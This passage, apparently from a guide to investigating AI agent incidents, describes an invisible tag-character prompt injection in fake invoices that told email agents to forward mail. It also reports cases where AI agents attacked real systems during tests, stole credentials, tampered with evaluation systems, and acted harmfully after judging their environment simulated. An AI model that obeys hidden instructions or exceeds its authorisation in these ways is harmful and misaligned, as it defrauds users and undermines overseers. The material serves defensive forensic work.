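| Incoming email | Flag, then remove from the model's copy | Keep where the script or an emoji needs them | Keep in right-to-left or mixed text; flag elsewhere | Tags spell words, or the assistant can act without approval |
| Document or web page | Flag, then remove from the model's copy | Keep where the script or an emoji needs them | Keep in right-to-left or mixed text; flag elsewhere | Extracted text and the visible page differ in a way that affects the task |
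| Tool description or agent skill | Block | Flag unless the script or an emoji needs them | Block unless the text is right-to-left or mixed | The definition no longer matches the approved hash |
| Command, file name or web address | Block | Show labels and ask | Block | Always, if the text contains any invisible character |
| Source code | Block the change | Flag outside text meant for users | Flag and show labels | A reviewer can't explain why the character is there |
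| Evidence for an investigation | Keep and label | Keep and label | Keep, and show only as labels | Someone wants to give the text to an AI tool |

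## Reconstructing an incident from the record

A fraud campaign from October 2026 shows what an investigator might have to work out after an incident. On 22 October, the email security company Sublime Security observed fake invoices that contained an invisible instruction for AI agents. Sublime published its report four days later, and *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the findings.

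### What each reader of the October invoices received

The senders impersonated a North American cybersecurity company and asked for about $88,000. They posed as the chief executive or a co-founder of the target company and usually wrote to its financial controller. The emails offered a 10% discount that would soon expire, and included fabricated reply chains that made the invoice look like part of an existing conversation.

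The hidden instruction was for an agent to forward the email and its PDF to an address at the target's own domain. The senders wrote it in tag characters and put it in a part of the email's HTML that they had styled to stay off the screen and marked as hidden from assistive technology.

| Reader | Probably received | What could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted employee | The invoice and the fake thread | A mail program that labels hidden characters |
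| Screen reader user | The same visible text | A mail program that drops the "hidden" marking; the voice or braille table might then convey something |
| Email agent | The visible text and the instruction | An extractor that follows the styling, a filter for tag characters, or an agent that reads only the email's plain-text version |

AI-based mail filters may also read an email. According to Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, some attackers hide text in emails to make these filters classify malicious messages as harmless.

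Sublime tested the October emails on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting the email. Responses of the last two kinds show that the model received and decoded the hidden text. When a model didn't mention the text, as in the earlier tests of other models, its response doesn't show whether a filter had removed the text.

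Trent mentions no agent that forwarded one of these emails, either at a target company or in Sublime's tests. The campaign is therefore good evidence that fraudsters now try to recruit email agents, but not that they succeed.

### The procedure, from stored bytes to a comparison

Suppose one of these emails had reached the company whose mail assistant has served as the example so far, and the assistant had forwarded the invoice to accounts payable. An investigator could proceed as follows:

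1. **Preserve the stored bytes and the configuration.** Stop automatic deletion for the relevant records and export every saved layer. Save the assistant's instructions, permissions and mail rules, and the versions of its extractor, filter and model, before anyone updates it. Start a custody record.
2. **Verify the hashes.** Compare each exported file with the hash in the log, and the log's latest link with the copy held outside the company. Write down any mismatch without trying to repair it.
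3. **Work on a copy in a tool that shows code points.** GitHub (2025) recommends an editor such as Visual Studio Code, but an editor may miss some characters, so keep a hex dump open too.
4. **Decode one step at a time**, and save each result as a separate file. In the message as it arrived, TAG SPACE may appear as `=F3=A0=80=A0`, or as `&#xE0020;` in the HTML. A search for the character itself will miss both.
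5. **List the unusual characters with their positions.** This script uses the `HIDDEN` pattern from the previous section:

```
text = open("copy.txt", "rb").read().decode("utf-8")
for m in HIDDEN.finditer(text):
    offset = len(text[:m.start()].encode("utf-8"))
    print(offset, f"U+{ord(m[0]):04X}", unicodedata.name(m[0], "no name"))
```

6. **Rebuild each party's view.** Open the message in the mail program that the employee used, repeat any screen reader review with the recorded settings, and run the recorded version of the extractor.
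7. **Mark where the views part**, and note the evidence for each one.

For the altered "funding", the script prints `3 U+E0020 TAG SPACE`. An empty list doesn't rule out hidden text, because people can also hide ordinary letters. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four common techniques that the security company Barracuda named from its research on a different campaign: HTML comments, text made invisible by styling, Base64 and zero-width characters. Only the zero-width characters would appear in the script's list, so the investigator also has to compare the extracted text with the rendered page.

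In the invented case, the comparison might look like this:

| Layer or view | Hidden instruction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source bytes | Present | The mail server's copy; its hash matches |
| Employee's screen | Absent | The same mail program, version and font |
| Extracted text | Present | Saved text; the recorded extractor gives the same bytes |
| Request body | Present | Saved body; its hash matches |
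| Token sequence | Unknown | The provider runs the model |

The views begin to differ where the mail program renders the page. The extractor and the application passed the instruction on. The company's records end at the model service.

### What a screenshot, a transcript and a copied log line can prove

Investigators often start with less than this, such as a picture from a colleague or a few lines pasted into a chat.

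| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | What one program drew on one machine | The bytes, or what a colleague or a model received |
| Transcript | The order of the messages and tool calls it contains | Invisible characters, added instructions or shortened passages, unless the software saved them |
| Copied log line | The text that survived copying | That a character missing from the copy was missing from the log |

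A screenshot should also come with details of the machine it was taken on. When Language Log readers saw different things in the same file of tag characters, one of them asked others which machine, operating system and browser version they were using.

A missing log entry is weak evidence that nothing happened. In November 2025 OpenAI split one of its services into smaller ones and failed to set a variable needed for publishing customers' audit logs. The new service then dropped the log events for the functions it had taken over. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, so OpenAI learned of the problem from a customer. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026. An investigator who found no entries for those functions during those months could not have told whether anyone had used them.

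### From presence to cause

In the invented case, the request body proves that the application sent the hidden instruction, but not that the instruction caused the assistant to forward the invoice. The employee might have asked the assistant to send all invoices to accounts payable, or a mail rule might have forwarded this one.

The visible text could also be responsible. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports a case in which a fake thread alone misled an AI summarizer. The October emails also had fake threads, so an investigator who stopped after finding the tag characters might blame the wrong part of the message.

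An address that appears only in the hidden text would show that the assistant received that text, but only if the assistant's tool log contains the exact address. The hidden instruction in the October emails used an address with extra text after a plus sign. Many mail systems ignore the extra text when they deliver a message, so a delivery log may record only the mailbox's ordinary address, which the assistant could have found in the company directory.

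If the exact address is lost, the investigator can replay the request with and without the invisible characters, keeping everything else the same, including the fake thread. The hidden instruction can still work, so the investigator should replace the forwarding tool with a mock that records each attempt but sends nothing. Before starting, the investigator should decide what counts as forwarding and how many runs to make. The two versions should be run in random order so that a change at the provider affects both.

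Here are invented results from 100 runs:

| Version | Forwarded | Did not forward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the characters | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Without them | 1 | 49 | 50 |

The forwarding rates are 36% and 2%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the characters made no difference. In that case, the same 19 runs would have forwarded the invoice anyway, and only chance would have put 18 of them in one group. Let C(*n*, *k*) be the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The probability that 18 or all 19 fall in the group with the characters is:

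[C(50, 18) × C(50, 1) + C(50, 19) × C(50, 0)] ÷ C(100, 19) ≈ 0.000007

An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the two-sided p-value is 0.000014, or about 1 in 71,000. In Python, `scipy.stats.fisher_exact([[18, 32], [1, 49]])` does the same calculation.

Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the difference. The characters made forwarding more likely in the replay, by 34 percentage points in these runs and plausibly by anywhere from 19 to 48. But 1 in 71,000 isn't the probability that the characters were harmless in the original incident. If the replay reproduces the original conditions, about one of the 18 forwarded invoices would have been forwarded anyway, so the characters were probably the cause. That estimate is rough because the 2% rests on a single run. If the true rate without the characters were 10%, which the results don't quite rule out, about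 five of the 18 would have been forwarded anyway.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the model responded to the hidden words or to the presence of a strange string of characters. A third set of runs, with the same number of meaningless tag characters, would distinguish these possibilities. A fourth set, without the fake thread, would show how much the visible deception contributed.

Anthropic used a similar method, which it calls resampling, after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in an incident and edited the evidence it saw. When they added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with it much less often. Claude Mythos 5's behaviour changed little when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal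 research model had stopped on its own in the original incident, but continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. A model's behaviour in a single run, even the original one, can therefore differ from how it usually behaves.

### What defeats a replay

**Random sampling** is the easiest problem to solve, because the investigator can make more runs. If an assistant forwards the invoice 36% of the time, a single replay will look harmless 64% of the time, and five replays will all look harmless about 11% of the time (0.64⁵ ≈ 0.11).

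**A changed model** is harder to deal with. If the provider has updated or withdrawn the recorded version, a replay tests a different model. A large difference would still show that the characters can influence an assistant of this kind, but finding no difference would reveal little about the original model.

**Missing context** can also change the outcome. The assistant may have had earlier messages, saved memories or instructions added by the provider. In Anthropic's investigation, separate copies of Mythos 5 received the results of the original's tool calls one at a time, without the preceding context, and were much more likely than the original to recognise signs of a real system. A request that contains only the suspicious email may therefore wrongly suggest that the email caused the behaviour, or that it didn't.

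**Tools whose state has changed since the incident** cause similar trouble. The mailbox has new messages, and a web page may have changed. The imitation tools should return the results saved at the time. If the assistant requests something that has no saved result, the investigator should stop the run and report it separately instead of inventing a reply.

A model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic tested two newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, and they took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

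### When the exact input is lost

Other systems may still hold parts of a lost input. With a filter log like the one in the "funding" record, an investigator can restore the removed characters and check the result against the original's hash. For tag characters, the investigator can read the hidden text from the list of removals alone. If only a hash survives, the investigator needs a copy of the input from another source to check against it.

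The mail server may have the original message in a mailbox, in quarantine or on a backup. A copy from another company would be a poor substitute in the October case, because the senders adapted the forwarding address to each target. A web archive may have a copy of a web page from the time, but the copy shows only what the archive's software received.

Sizes can provide a clue even if the removed text is gone. Suppose the cleaned copy of a request takes 400 tokens, but the provider reported 1,200, and a proxy recorded a request 800 bytes longer than the cleaned copy. The missing part had about one token per byte, whereas 800 bytes of ordinary English would have added only about 200 tokens. With GPT-4's tokenizer, 200 tag characters in UTF-8 would fit both figures. Other rare characters would too, so the sizes can support a suspicion but can't identify the text. The investigator should also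 check ordinary requests from the same day, since the provider may add tokens.

The wording of a finding should match the evidence that remains:

| What survives | A fair finding |
|---|---|
| The request body, with a hosted model | "The application sent the hidden instruction to the model service. We don't know whether the provider removed it before the model ran." |
| Only the original email | "The email contained a hidden instruction. We have no record of what the assistant received." |
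| A log line without hidden characters, from a pipeline that removes them | "The log can't show whether the input contained hidden characters." |
| A clean log line and a successful pipeline test from the same week | "The logged text contained none of the characters we tested. The pipeline was preserving them that week." |
| The request body and the replay above | "The hidden characters made forwarding much more likely in our replay and were probably a cause of the incident." |
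| No text, hashes or sizes | "We can't determine what the assistant received." |

In the third and last cases, "We found no evidence of hidden text" is literally true, but most readers will take it to mean that there was no hidden text.

### What the 2026 incident reports say about their records

OpenAI and Anthropic both published investigations of serious agent incidents in 2026. The evidence they and outside reviewers describe is mostly transcripts, and the reports give useful details about the number of transcripts searched, the dates covered and who read them.

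Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) is based on a review of 141,006 test runs. It also reports the most important part of the input, a prompt telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. By September, Anthropic had found that its search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

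The September report also corrects Anthropic's July explanation that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite strong evidence against it. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. Because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, it could test its first explanation and revise it. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check the analysis.

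OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings. The AI evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour and published their own report.

METR (2026) states that OpenAI set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and that virtually all the transcripts its team reviewed dated from 7 July or later. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of credits. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces a statement that three investigators worked at OpenAI over a total of six days, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions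 except where the report says so. These details show readers how much the outside investigators could check and who set the limits.

But the word "transcript" doesn't specify which layer of the text it records. Anthropic must have kept more than a simple chat log, because it was able to restart its models partway through an incident. Even so, a transcript may not contain every byte of the input. This matters little for Anthropic's main findings, which concern visible prompts and recorded actions, but it would matter a great deal in a dispute about invisible characters.

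Agents can also threaten the records themselves. On 19 July, OpenAI agents stole company credentials and tampered with its cloud environment, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026). The agents targeted automated systems that evaluate models, though OpenAI said the records those systems reviewed were not ultimately affected. After an incident like this, investigators need to explain in their report how they know the records are intact. Hashes stored where the agents couldn't access them would be good evidence.

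Published reports also cover only some incidents. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) revealed an incident that OpenAI had not disclosed. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which the company said it had historically treated misalignment largely as a research question and reported it in research publications. For the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI followed the usual procedure for security incidents and disclosed it the day after it began working with Hugging Face.

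### A checklist for someone else's incident report

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep certain information and give it to investigators on request. It names activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. A report based on such material should also answer these questions:

1. Which layer did the investigators examine: source bytes, extracted text, request body or token sequence?
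2. Could the agent, or anyone with an interest in the outcome, have changed the record? Do hashes from an independent source match?
3. Did a test from about the same time show that the log pipeline kept invisible characters?
4. Which dates, systems and transcripts did the search cover, and who set those limits?
5. What did the people involved see, hear or feel, and with which programs and settings?
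6. Does the report distinguish between text that was in a file, text that reached the model, text that the model could decode, and text that it acted on?
7. Which other causes did the investigators test, including the visible text and the user's own request?
8. If they replayed the incident, how many runs did they make of each version, and did the model, context and tool results match the original?
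9. Does the explanation depend on what the model wrote about its own reasons?
10. What did the investigators redact, who paid them, and can an outsider check any of the evidence?
11. Where the input is lost, does the report say so, or does it treat a clean log as proof that nothing was there?
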